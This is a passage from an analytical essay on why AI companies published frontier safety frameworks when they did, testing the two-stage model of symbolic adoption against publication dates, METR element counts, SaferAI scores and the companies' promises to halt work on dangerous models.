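These results help answer Tolbert and Zucker's question of why a structure that changes nothing would continue to impress anyone. Perhaps not everyone knew that it changed nothing. Investors could see that an announcement mentioned no awards, but Westphal and Zajac did not assume that investors knew how often no awards ever followed. Each investor also had to guess how others would react, and prices had risen after earlier announcements.

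Unused plans also seem to have reduced the pressure on companies to make other changes. Many investors wanted companies to stop letting the chief executive chair the board, whose job is to supervise the chief executive. In companies that had adopted an unused plan in the previous three years, the odds of separating the two jobs were less than half those in companies that had adopted no plan. Symbolic adoption can therefore do harm even when nobody relies on the policy, if it persuades people that they no longer need to ask for something stronger.

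The companies' explanations are also a reason for caution about the survey of hospital executives. Westphal and Zajac found in earlier research that companies at first tended to justify these plans as a way to keep talented managers, and that the argument about shareholders' interests became common later. Yet the plans justified by the shareholder argument were no different from the others. If companies describe the same policy in whatever terms are fashionable, differences between the reasons early and late adopters give may partly reflect a change in what sounds acceptable.

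#### Later adopters may have learned that they could

Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied share buybacks, another promise that companies could easily break. A company announcing a buyback says how many of its own shares it intends to purchase, but not when, and it may buy none. Over six years in the late 1980s and early 1990s, companies were more likely to leave their programmes unused if their top executives had power over the board. They were also more likely to do so if their leaders had reason to know this was possible, from their own experience or through connections to other companies.

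This could lead late adopters to implement less even if their original motives were the same. A company that adopts a policy five years after the first adopters may have seen several others ignore it without consequences, while the first adopters had few such examples. The late adopter might start out intending to follow the policy, then stop when that becomes expensive because it doesn't expect to be penalized. But early adopters can also see others ignore the policy, so any lead they have in implementation might shrink with time.

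An organisation can also fall short unintentionally. AcaWiki's *The rhetoric and reality of Total Quality Management* summarises research by Mark Zbaracki, who interviewed between 9 and 16 people in each of five organisations that had adopted TQM. He found that how people described TQM differed greatly from how they practised it, partly because some did not know what the programme involved or found its statistical methods intimidating. They still passed on stories of its success.

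### The claim about implementation holds up better

The two-stage model's claim about motive has not held up well. Hospital executives reported economic and social motives in both periods, and the utilities that joined first were under the most outside pressure. Donaldson's objection means late adopters may have had good technical reasons. The 1994 study of pay plans supports the claim, but only by inferring motives from conduct.

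There is better evidence that late adopters implement less. The strongest evidence comes from the pay plans, because researchers could see whether a company had used its plan. The evidence from utilities also supports this, although their emissions are harder to interpret. Delmas and Montes-Sancho also cite research by Delmas and Keller on WasteWise, a government waste-reduction programme, which found that companies that joined late did not follow up with action. The hospital survey supports the claim indirectly, since the reasons that were more common among late adopters were also associated with less extensive implementation.

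All of these cases are American, and none involves a policy about risks that have not yet occurred. The organisations could also do little to follow through without facing serious consequences. Late adopters might behave differently where outsiders can check compliance or a regulator can punish failure.

Even where the pattern is real, it may not reveal much about a single company. In an invented example, 40% of early adopters and 65% of late adopters never used their pay plans. With equal numbers in each group, the overall rate would be close to the 52% in the 1998 study. If one early and one late adopter were picked at random, there would be a 39% chance that only the early adopter had used its plan, a 14% chance that only the late adopter had, and a 47% chance that both or neither had. Someone who always trusted the early adopter more would be right more often than wrong, but in nearly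 half of all pairs the two companies would not differ.

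## Why firms published when they did

The early publishers mostly explained their frameworks by citing dangers they expected from future models, while at least four of the seven deadline publishers cited their promise in Seoul. This pattern resembles the two-stage model, in which early adopters act for technical reasons and later ones for legitimacy, but the early publishers were also responding to a government, and one deadline publisher had helped set up a board to review powerful models as early as 2021.

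### The early publishers' reasons

When Anthropic announced its policy in September 2023, it said the policy would help it manage the increasingly severe risks that more capable models would bring. The policy required Anthropic to pause training if its models outgrew its safety measures, so anyone at the company who wanted to train a larger model would have a reason to solve the safety problems first. Besides these technical reasons, Anthropic hoped that competitors would adopt the same standard and start a "race to the top", that customers would benefit as they do from safety tests on new cars and aircraft, and that policymakers would find the document useful.

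Anthropic's chief executive made the technical case more fully that November, in a speech published as *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*. He argued that AI models improve predictably overall, but that it is very hard to predict when a model will acquire a particular dangerous skill, such as the ability to build biological weapons. A developer therefore has to test often and decide in advance how it will respond.

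Amodei also said that he had spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months, and that one of his co-founders had spent half of theirs. This is better evidence of technical reasons than a statement of aims would be, because a company that only wanted a respectable document could have produced one in less time. But it is Anthropic's own account, which Amodei gave to an audience of governments.

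When OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, its head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, gave a technical reason. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) quotes him as saying, "We really need to have science." Dragan and colleagues presented Google DeepMind's framework as preparation for risks "beyond the reach of present-day models". They called it exploratory and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025.

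All three companies were preparing for a problem they did not yet have. Anthropic judged that existing models, including its own, showed early signs of dangerous abilities but could not yet give useful help with a biological weapon. OpenAI (2023) had found that GPT-4 could shorten some weapons-related research by several hours, but that access to the model alone was not enough to let someone acquire a weapon. In the cities that Tolbert and Zucker studied, by contrast, patronage was already causing trouble. An outsider could check whether a city was large and badly run, but would have had to take an AI company's forecast largely on trust.

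### The request before the Bletchley summit

Governments also put pressure on the early publishers. In July 2023 several AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Two months later Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before an international summit at Bletchley Park in November. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine areas for the companies to cover, beginning with "responsible capability scaling", the government's term for the approach that safety frameworks take.

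Amazon's answer to the government, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), reproduces the question. The government asked for any draft or finished policy on how the company managed the development and deployment of increasingly capable models, including the conditions under which it would consider it unsafe to continue. This was close to a request for a safety framework, eight months before the Seoul summit. Donelan also made the case in public, telling a London technology conference that responsible capability scaling should become as common as a smoke alarm in the kitchen, TechInformed reported.

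Anthropic published its policy on 19 September, the same month as the request. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's reply to the government, welcomed Britain's support for the idea, said that the company would like every frontier developer to adopt such a policy, and added, "This motivated the publication". "This" could mean the government's support or Anthropic's own view that such policies were important. Amodei's three months of work probably came before publication, in which case the drafting began before September. The request may have influenced the timing, but it probably did not give Anthropic the idea, which the company credits to ARC Evals (now METR).

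The other two received the request earlier in the process. In late October, OpenAI told the government that it was developing a framework and setting up a team to run it. It also announced these plans to the public in *Frontier risk and preparedness*, so abandoning them would have been embarrassing. It published the framework less than two months after telling the government.

Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes a team already exploring frameworks and outlines one possible design. Under this design, the company would assign each model to a risk category before training, based on the results of similar models, and check during training that the model was not far exceeding expectations. An expert committee could relax the safeguards afterwards if the evidence supported it.

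Google DeepMind published its framework almost seven months later, four days before the Seoul summit opened. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss it there. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, described the document as very short and expressed hope that this was because the company had been rushing to finish before the summit. Because the design dates from 2023, Google DeepMind is unlikely to have invented the framework for Seoul, but the summit may well have determined when it came out.

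Seven companies received the British request: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their responses give a rough indication of how much pressure mattered. Three published early, three published around the February 2025 deadline, and Inflection never published a framework. The request may have encouraged some companies to publish, but it doesn't by itself explain why three did so early.

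One reason to publish early may have been the reputation gained by going first. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observe in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* that many AI companies want to be seen as responsible, and that some might improve their frameworks to be considered the best. Amodei reminded his audience at Bletchley that Anthropic had been the first major AI company to publish. He also described such policies as a prototype for regulation and hoped that governments would take the best elements of each. A company whose policy influenced the law would have less to change to comply with it.

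Anthropic's reasons therefore fit Kennedy and Fiss's hospital survey better than they fit the two-stage model. Early adopters in that survey wanted social as well as economic gains.

### The later publishers' reasons

Four companies that published close to the deadline linked their frameworks to Seoul. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) "has its genesis" in the Seoul commitments, according to its opening paragraph. Amazon called its framework consistent with its endorsement of the commitments, and Meta (2025) said it was sharing its own "in line with the commitment". G42 cited both Seoul and the declaration that governments had signed at Bletchley. It also described itself as one of the first AI companies in the Middle East to introduce such a framework, so a company can seek credit for being early even when it publishes in the last week before the deadline.

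Company statements that cite the promise made at Seoul to publish a framework are weak evidence of motive. A company that had made the promise would probably mention it when publishing, whether or not it also found the framework useful. The early publishers could not have cited the promise because they published before the Seoul summit.

The early publishers also took the deadline into account once it was set. Just before the Paris summit, OpenAI released *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), and Google DeepMind published a revised framework in the same week as Meta and G42.

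Some observers suspected from the start that firms that published near the deadline were adopting frameworks only symbolically. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that more frameworks would follow within a week as companies "try to look like they're meeting" the commitments. It was largely right about the timing, but a sincere company might also have taken until the February deadline to finish a difficult document.

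#### Practices that came before the documents

A publication date also shows only when a company made its policy public, and Microsoft had been doing some of the work for years before it published. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with OpenAI. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before release. Microsoft said they had established the process in 2021, "well ahead of regulation or external commitments mandating the same".

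OpenAI's submission confirms that the board existed and had to approve such releases by either company. It adds that the board considered only whether to deploy a model, not whether to train one, and that GPT-4 was the first model to qualify for review. The arrangement was therefore narrower than a full safety framework and had little use in its first years. Still, ranking the companies by publication date would put Microsoft more than a year behind OpenAI, even though they had shared one of the central practices all along.

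Amazon had less to report in 2023. It tested its Titan models for risks and concluded that they would not help a malicious person do more harm than the internet already allowed. It offered no thresholds for future models, arguing that researchers first needed to agree on what a "capability" was and how to measure one. A company with weaker models and little need for a framework would take this position, but it would also suit a company that wanted to avoid commitments.

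There is less evidence about the other firms. METR cites an assessment of biological risk by Meta, so Meta was doing at least some relevant testing by about the time it published. G42 announced a new governance board and a public leaderboard of model risks along with its framework, which suggests that the deadline prompted some activity beyond writing the framework.

#### Naver and Magic

The two interim publishers fit neither stage of the model well. Naver published almost eight months before it had to, and Magic had no deadline. Magic also seems to have had no urgent technical need, since it promised in its policy to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deployed frontier coding models. Much like the early publishers, Magic was writing the rules in advance, but it was well behind them.

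### Whether a company's characteristics predict its date

Applying Tolbert and Zucker's method to AI companies requires a measure of which ones most needed a framework. Using lists that other people drew up for their own purposes in 2023 helps avoid choosing a measure that happens to fit the publication dates.

The table compares firms by whether they were on the British government's list of seven leading developers, whether they were founding members of the Frontier Model Forum and, more simply, whether they are American. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. Google DeepMind is based in London but counts as American because it signed as part of Google.

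| Characteristic | Early publishers | Interim and deadline publishers | Non-publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the British request | 3 of 3 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 8 |
| Founded the Frontier Model Forum | 3 of 3 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| American | 3 of 3 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 8 |

The first two characteristics predict early publication well. If the three early publishers had been picked at random from the twenty signatories, all three would have been on the British list about one time in 33, and all three would have been founders of the Forum about one time in 285. These results are not independent, because every founder was also on the British list.

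Being American is a weaker guide to timing, since three signatories chosen at random would all be American about one time in seven. It is more closely associated with whether a company published at all, as nine of the eleven American signatories published, compared with three of the nine others.

The two-stage model also predicts that these characteristics stop mattering later. Of the fifteen signatories still without a framework at the start of 2025, four had received the British request. Three of those four published around the deadline, compared with four of the other eleven. Signatories that had received the request still published at a higher rate, which is mild evidence against the model, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large almost one time in four.

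Other characteristics are less helpful:

- **Computing power** does not explain the order in any simple way. OpenAI developed its frontier models on Microsoft's supercomputers, yet published fourteen months before Microsoft. NVIDIA, which supplies the chips for much of the industry, was a deadline publisher.
- **Safety staff** may be a result of a framework as well as a cause. Amodei said that several of Anthropic's teams had to hire much faster to meet the policy's requirements, and OpenAI created its Preparedness team partly to write its framework. Only staff numbers from before each company began drafting would be a fair predictor.
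- **Business models** might affect how much a framework costs. OpenAI kept the weights of its most powerful models away from everyone except Microsoft, so it could add restrictions after release. Meta lets others download the weights of many of its models and cannot take them back. But Amazon also protected its models' weights, and it published in the same month as Meta.

The best predictor of when a company published seems to be whether it was a leading developer of frontier models. This is also the trait that makes motives hardest to identify. A leading developer would expect to encounter dangerous capabilities first, which is a technical reason to publish early. It would also attract the most attention from governments and journalists, employ more people who could write a framework, and have more influence over any future law.

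Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel, combined these reasons in an interview for Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). He said the company had to be at the forefront of safety because it was "at the forefront of the capabilities development". He could have meant that its models would be the first to become dangerous or that people expected more of a leader, and both may well have been true.

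To separate the effect of need from that of public attention, researchers would have to find companies that had a great need for a framework but received little attention, or the reverse. Few signatories come close. Magic, an obscure company, published fairly early, which suggests that a firm needed neither a leading position nor heavy scrutiny to do so. Microsoft was under heavy scrutiny and published late, but it got its frontier models from OpenAI, which already had a framework. Microsoft may have seen little need for its own until it began to plan its own frontier models.

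### Outside help and a common template

Several companies had outside help with their frameworks. METR, under its earlier name, advised Anthropic on its policy, particularly on how to test whether a model could act autonomously. It had also tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. In February 2025 Amazon thanked METR for feedback on its draft, and G42 said it had built its framework with METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk.

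SaferAI had already compared Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's, so G42 was advised by an organisation that knew the existing frameworks well. G42 credited the two groups with helping to shape its governance and risk-reduction plans. Neither company's acknowledgement means its advisers endorsed its framework, and METR explicitly declines to endorse the frameworks it lists.

The Frontier Model Forum spread the template among the companies themselves. Amazon and Meta joined its four founders later, and all six members published frameworks. Amazon used a Forum paper to explain uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without an AI model. Microsoft said it would draw on the Forum's practices for security and other safeguards. The Forum's *Safety Frameworks Workstream* also lists a paper on thresholds, but it is dated 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline,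 and probably came too late to influence many first drafts.

Another source was the British government, which published guidance alongside the companies' answers in October 2023. It meant the guidance to inform developers' safety policies and had consulted companies, academics and campaigners while writing it. Anthropic had already published its framework by then, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not. Dragan and colleagues wrote that Google DeepMind's framework followed "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", the phrase the government had promoted. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024) later described the framework as broadly similar to those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

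The hospital study treated a standard programme as a sign of conformity, which is harder to do with safety frameworks. Two of the three early publishers could already draw on a rival's policy and a government's guidance, and some of the late ones listened to specialists who had worked on the first framework. A company would have had good reason to ask METR for advice whether it wanted its framework to work or wanted a respected name in its acknowledgements.

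Templates and earlier frameworks also make new ones easier to write. Anthropic's chief executive drafted much of the first framework himself. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a partly completed example that any developer may copy without permission. That template appeared six months after the Paris deadline, but by February 2025 a late publisher could study at least five other frameworks. A late company might therefore have spent much less effort than Anthropic even if it cared just as much.

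### Why a shared deadline hides motives

An outsider can learn little about a company's sincerity from seeing it publish by a deadline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 companies sign a promise to publish, and that 50 are sincere while the other 50 want a framework only for appearances. By the deadline, 90% of the sincere companies publish, as do 70% of the symbolic ones, which would rather not be caught breaking a public promise. Of the 80 companies that publish, 45 are sincere, or about 56%, compared with 50% of all signers.

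| | Sincere | Symbolic | Total | Share sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 45 | 35 | 80 | 56% |
| Did not publish | 5 | 15 | 20 | 25% |

Before the deadline, an outsider would give a company a 50% chance of being sincere. If the company publishes, the chance rises only to 56%, because most sincere companies and most symbolic ones publish. The deadline makes publishing less informative by persuading more companies to do it. If the company does not publish, the chance falls to 25%, because symbolic companies are three times as likely as sincere ones to miss the deadline.

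The real rates must have been different, because only 60% of signatories published. With the invented rates, between 70% and 90% would normally publish, whatever the mix of sincere and symbolic companies. But the inference depends on the ratio between the two rates. If 45% of sincere companies and 35% of symbolic ones had published, an outsider would still put the chance that a company that published was sincere at 56%.

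Publishing without a deadline can be much stronger evidence of sincerity. If 20% of sincere companies would do so and only 5% of symbolic ones, an early publisher would have an 80% chance of being sincere. But this depends on symbolic companies having little reason to go first. If 15% of them published early to impress governments and influence regulation, the figure would fall to 57%, almost the same as for the deadline publishers.

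The case for trusting early publishers more therefore depends on how attractive it was to publish early for reputation alone. Few people outside the field had heard of such policies in September 2023, and Anthropic accepted an obligation to pause that none of its competitors had published. By May 2024, two rivals had frameworks and a summit was about to begin, so Google DeepMind could expect more attention for publishing and more criticism for not doing so. An early date is probably better evidence of sincerity for Anthropic than for Google DeepMind, though both published early.

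### The companies that did not publish

In the invented example, failing to publish is a strong sign that a company is not sincere. That holds only if sincere companies would nearly always publish, but some of the eight real non-publishers may have had less use for a framework. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* says that responsible capability scaling is specifically for frontier AI and does not suit less capable systems.

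Suppose that half of the companies well behind the frontier are sincere, and that 40% of the sincere ones and 30% of the symbolic ones would publish. Not publishing would then lower the chance that a company is sincere only from 50% to 46%. An outsider would need to know how capable a company's models were before inferring much from its failure to publish.

IBM and Samsung may have believed that the existing documents they offered instead covered the parts of the subject relevant to their businesses, or they may have found offering them easier than setting thresholds for severe risks. Their choice of documents is consistent with both explanations.

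The three Chinese companies that did not publish, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, also answered to different authorities. Zhang and colleagues explain that since August 2023, China has required companies to register certain public AI services and pass a security assessment before releasing them. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a separate domestic pledge to test their models for safety. A Chinese developer might reasonably have cared more about satisfying its own regulators than about a summit in Paris. But Zhang and colleagues find that the Chinese rules mainly concern content and security, so complying with them would not have replaced a framework for catastrophic risks.

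Developers behind the frontier could also write a framework. METR has drafted an example for such developers, and Magic published a policy before it had deployed a frontier model. MiniMax and 01.AI had the best excuse for missing the deadline because they joined the commitments late, but NVIDIA joined when they did and still published within weeks.

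## What early and late frameworks commit firms to

NVIDIA published its framework within weeks of joining the Seoul commitments, but included only five of the nine elements that METR looks for. Microsoft published at about the same time and included all nine. The two-stage model predicts that late frameworks will be thinner than early ones or closer to a standard form. Whether they are thinner depends largely on how one classifies Naver and Magic. They do not seem more standard, because the deadline publishers wrote both the frameworks most similar to the early ones and those least similar to them.

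Two assessments cover all twelve frameworks. METR records whether each framework contains certain elements. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, grades how fully each one meets 65 criteria. The table gives element counts from METR's March and December 2025 editions and overall scores from a later revision of the SaferAI study, which has "Providers" in its title instead of "Companies".

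| Group | Company | METR elements, March 2025 | METR elements, December 2025 | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Anthropic | 9 | 9 | 34% |
| Early | OpenAI | 9 | 9 | 33% |
| Early | Google DeepMind | 9 | 9 | 20% |
| Interim | Magic | 7 | 7 | 11% |
| Interim | Naver | 5 | 5 | 10% |
| Deadline | G42 | 9 | 9 | 24% |
| Deadline | Meta | 8 | 9 | 21% |
| Deadline | Microsoft | 9 | 9 | 18% |
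| Deadline | Amazon | 8 | 8 | 18% |
| Deadline | xAI | 5 | 6 | 16% |
| Deadline | NVIDIA | 3 | 5 | 16% |
| Deadline | Cohere | 3 | 4 | 8% |

### METR's nine elements

In a safety framework, METR looks for capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on released models, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities, a testing schedule, accountability, and rules for updating the framework.

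In December 2025 the early publishers' frameworks had all nine elements, the interim publishers' averaged 6, and the deadline publishers' averaged 7.1 but ranged from four to nine. The deadline publishers had averaged 6.4 in METR's March edition, soon after the deadline. By December every framework included safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a rule for updates. The missing elements were mostly ones that could slow a company down or reduce its sales. Eight companies set conditions for halting development, and seven promised to test for a model's full abilities. Cohere's framework had no thresholds or halting conditions.

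The early publishers' perfect record is less impressive because of how METR chose the elements it checked for. METR drew up its list in 2024 from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so those three were almost certain to have every element. It then checked whether the other nine companies had the same elements, which meant a late publisher got no credit for an idea of its own, such as NVIDIA's promise to hold regular safety drills.

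The counts therefore measure how closely the later companies followed the first three. A company might include all nine elements because it had thought hard about what a framework needs, or because it had copied the headings. By the hospital study's standard, Meta, G42 and Microsoft would be conformists, and Cohere would have carefully tailored its framework. That is hard to believe of Cohere, because its framework contains no thresholds.

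Excluding the early publishers makes the comparison fairer, but the result is evidence against the two-stage model. Naver and Magic published well before they had to, yet their frameworks have fewer elements on average than those of the companies that published to meet the deadline.

### How SaferAI graded the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They deliberately set a standard that no AI company yet meets, to show how far the companies are from what regulators or investors might expect in other industries.

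A framework can receive 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. It gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 25% if it covers it partially with few details, and 50% if it has a structured approach with important gaps. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, reducing risk, and governance.

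Each area has its own weights. In risk identification, coverage of known risks counts for 40%, a search for unknown risks for 20%, and risk modelling, which traces how a model could lead to harm, for 40%. Google DeepMind scored 43%, 0% and 13% on these, which comes to about 22%. Meta scored 18%, 0% and 41%, which comes to about 23%. Google DeepMind covered more known risks and Meta modelled its risks better, but their totals are almost the same.

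No company scored well overall. The median was 18%, and a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 54%. SaferAI's grades are much stricter than METR's counts. METR credits OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon with stating when or how often they will test their models. SaferAI wanted a regular schedule, and gave Google DeepMind 10% on that criterion and the other three companies 0%.

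The scores cover only what the frameworks promise, so a company may score too low if its practices are careful but its document is sparse, or too high if it makes firm promises and ignores them. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company can therefore get credit for a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

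The grades also involve judgement, which matters when companies' scores are this close. For example, a policy on halting development counts for 3.25% of the total score, and Google DeepMind received 10% for its policy. A grade of 50% would have raised the company's overall score by 1.3 points, enough to match Meta's. The researchers published their reasons, and at least two of them reviewed every grade for consistency, but they accept that other evaluators might reasonably disagree.

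### Whether the early frameworks score higher

The early publishers average 29%, the interim publishers 10.5% and the deadline publishers 17.3%. We can rank the 12 companies by score to see whether chance could explain the early publishers' lead. The early publishers rank 1, 2 and 5, for a total of 8.

If publication dates had nothing to do with scores, any three of the twelve companies would be equally likely to be the early ones. Of the 220 possible groups of three, only four have ranks that add up to 8 or less: 1, 2 and 3; 1, 2 and 4; 1, 2 and 5; and 1, 3 and 4. The early publishers would do this well by chance only 1.8% of the time, which is strong evidence of a difference for so few companies.

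But the result depends on leaving Naver and Magic out of the early group. Including them lowers the early average to 21.6%, compared with 17.3% for the deadline publishers. Five companies chosen at random would rank at least this well about one time in three.

Magic and Naver could reasonably be grouped with either the early or the late adopters. The two-stage model concerns organisations that adopt a policy before others expect it of them. Magic had promised nobody a framework when it published, which suggests grouping it with Anthropic and OpenAI. Naver is a harder case, because it had already signed the Seoul commitments but published almost eight months before the deadline. But both firms published after the Seoul summit, when governments had set out what a framework should contain and three companies had provided examples. Placing the two firms in whichever group gave the more interesting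 result would bias the comparison.

Google DeepMind counts as early by only four days, and it scores lower than G42 and Meta, which published in the week before the Paris summit. A slightly earlier cutoff would leave only Anthropic and OpenAI in the early group, and they have the two highest scores by a wide margin. The scores are therefore stronger evidence that these two companies wrote fuller frameworks than that publishing early goes with a fuller framework.

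#### Other explanations for the gap

Stelling and colleagues name Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as the five companies with the most capable models. Meta and xAI score an average of 18.5%, well below the other three, which published early, so having a highly capable model may not be enough to lead a company to write a full framework. But with only five companies, the early three would rank this well by chance one time in five. Meta and xAI also score only slightly higher than the other five deadline publishers, which average 16.8%.

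SaferAI graded the frameworks in force in October 2025, not the first versions. By then, Anthropic had had two years to improve its policy, and Meta had had eight months. But revision does not always raise a score. Google DeepMind and xAI both lost marks for wording they had weakened during 2025. Google DeepMind finished one point behind Meta, so its earlier wording might have put it ahead. Anthropic has since replaced the version SaferAI graded.

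SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which ranked third. An organisation that knows the grading criteria could easily write a document that meets them, even without intending to. But any such advantage would raise the deadline publishers' average. Without G42, that average falls to 16.2%, and only two of 165 possible groups (1.2%) would score as well as the early publishers.

Other assessments have put Google DeepMind above Meta. Stelling and colleagues cite the AI Lab Watch scorecard, which gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. They suggest that their results differ because such assessments also cover safety research and the reports companies publish with their models. Meta's framework describes its approach to risk modelling and monitoring in more detail, whereas Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

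#### Where the early publishers lead

Group averages for SaferAI's four areas show where the early frameworks are fuller.

| Area | Early publishers | Interim publishers | Deadline publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26.7% | 9.5% | 14.4% |
| Setting and measuring acceptable risk | 23.3% | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| Reducing risk | 35.3% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Governance | 32.0% | 14.0% | 20.7% |

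The early publishers' biggest lead is in reducing risk, which includes security, safeguards against misuse and monitoring. One plausible reason is that companies find it easier to describe safeguards they have already built. Anthropic detailed the security measures for its baseline tier but mostly described desired outcomes for the next tier up. OpenAI likewise gave details for models at its "High" threshold but not its "Critical" one. Amazon, a deadline publisher, scored highest on security, with almost three pages that name particular encryption standards and its own system for managing encryption keys. It already ran a large cloud business, so it had many existing security measures to describe. Such detail may reflect a company's experience more than its sincerity.

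Early adopters' governance scores varied widely around their average. Anthropic scored 49% and OpenAI 35%, but Google DeepMind scored 12%, lower than every deadline publisher except Cohere. G42 scored 38%, partly because it set up a management committee on frontier AI risk and promised a yearly outside audit.

Such promises may also be easier to make for companies with less capable models. An annual audit of dangerous capabilities, for example, is a smaller burden for a company whose models have none. Companies outside the five leading developers scored best on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, but also that companies with less capable models may face less pressure to keep their promises.

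### The Midas Project's grades

The Midas Project graded the sixteen original signatories in February 2025, when most of the deadline publishers' frameworks were days old, so its grades are a useful check on scores from eight months later. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The Midas Project judged that ten of the sixteen had failed to meet every part of the commitment in public. Four signatories had published nothing, and IBM and Samsung had published documents but no framework for severe risks. If these six were among the ten, the other four were companies that had published a framework, including Meta and xAI.

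SaferAI also ranked Anthropic first. But its announcement gave no other company's letter grade, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI and Google DeepMind also did better than the deadline publishers. SaferAI criticised vague thresholds across all the companies, citing OpenAI, an early adopter, and Microsoft, a deadline publisher, as examples.

Tyler Johnston, the group's executive director, wrote on LessWrong that the grades covered firms' commitments as written and, where there was evidence, how firms had carried them out. He advised readers not to take the grades too seriously and called them "one opinionated take".

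Later grades suggest that the deadline publishers should not be treated as a single group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh, with a failing grade. The two companies had published their frameworks in the same month, though the index covers much more than frameworks.

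### Promises to stop

A promise to halt work on a dangerous model matters more for judging sincerity than most of the other criteria, because keeping it could be very expensive. The early publishers have no clear lead on this criterion. Stelling and colleagues gave their highest score for it, 50%, to Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Google DeepMind received 10%, less than every deadline publisher except Cohere, which received 0%.

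None of the four leading promises is firm. OpenAI promised to halt further development at its "Critical" threshold, but not to withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models, and mentioned withdrawing a released model as a last resort. Meta said it would stop development if it could not reduce a critical risk, but only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system in some circumstances.

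METR's lists differ from these grades on both Google DeepMind and xAI. METR credits Google DeepMind with conditions for halting development but does not credit xAI with them.

Several companies also made their safeguards depend on what is commercially practical or on what their rivals do. Meta promised certain security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable". tylerjohnston objected that this amounts to promising to act when it suits the company. He also pointed to Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, under which its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. He doubted that policies with such disclaimers fulfilled the Seoul commitments.

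OpenAI and Anthropic had comparable clauses. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk. In that case it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

The argument for these clauses is that without them, a cautious company would fall behind while the danger remained. The argument against them is that they make each company's standard depend on everyone else's, so one company that cuts corners allows the rest to do the same. Both arguments apply whether a company published its framework in 2023 or 2025. A sincere company might want such a clause because it does not expect its own restraint to help, and an insincere one might want a way out of its commitments.

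### Which threats the companies chose

The closest equivalent to the hospital study's test of tailoring is comparing which dangers each company covers and how it decides that a model has become dangerous.

The frameworks most often cover three dangers, which are help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. METR's December edition lists all three for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon, although Anthropic treats cyberattacks as a danger to investigate and has not set a threshold for them. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend. Magic adds a model's ability to copy itself and support itself through cybercrime.

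Of the deadline publishers, Microsoft and Amazon therefore come closest to the early publishers in their choice of dangers. Their methods look similar too. Microsoft rates each capability as low, medium, high or critical, the same four levels as OpenAI's first framework. Amazon has "Critical Capability Thresholds", while Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels". This would count as conformity in the hospital study, but Microsoft had a practical reason to use OpenAI's scale. The two companies reviewed models jointly, so a shared scale would have saved work.

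The early publishers had few examples to follow, and Anthropic had none. Anthropic's framework required a set of safeguards at each threshold. OpenAI's first framework instead rated a model's risk in four categories. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it rated high or lower. Google DeepMind identified the main routes to severe harm, then worked out the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause it.

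The two-stage model predicts this variety among early adopters. But it is weak evidence that they were adapting frameworks to their own needs, because no standard version existed yet. The more useful test is whether later companies, which did have examples, followed them.

### Meta's scenarios and xAI's benchmarks

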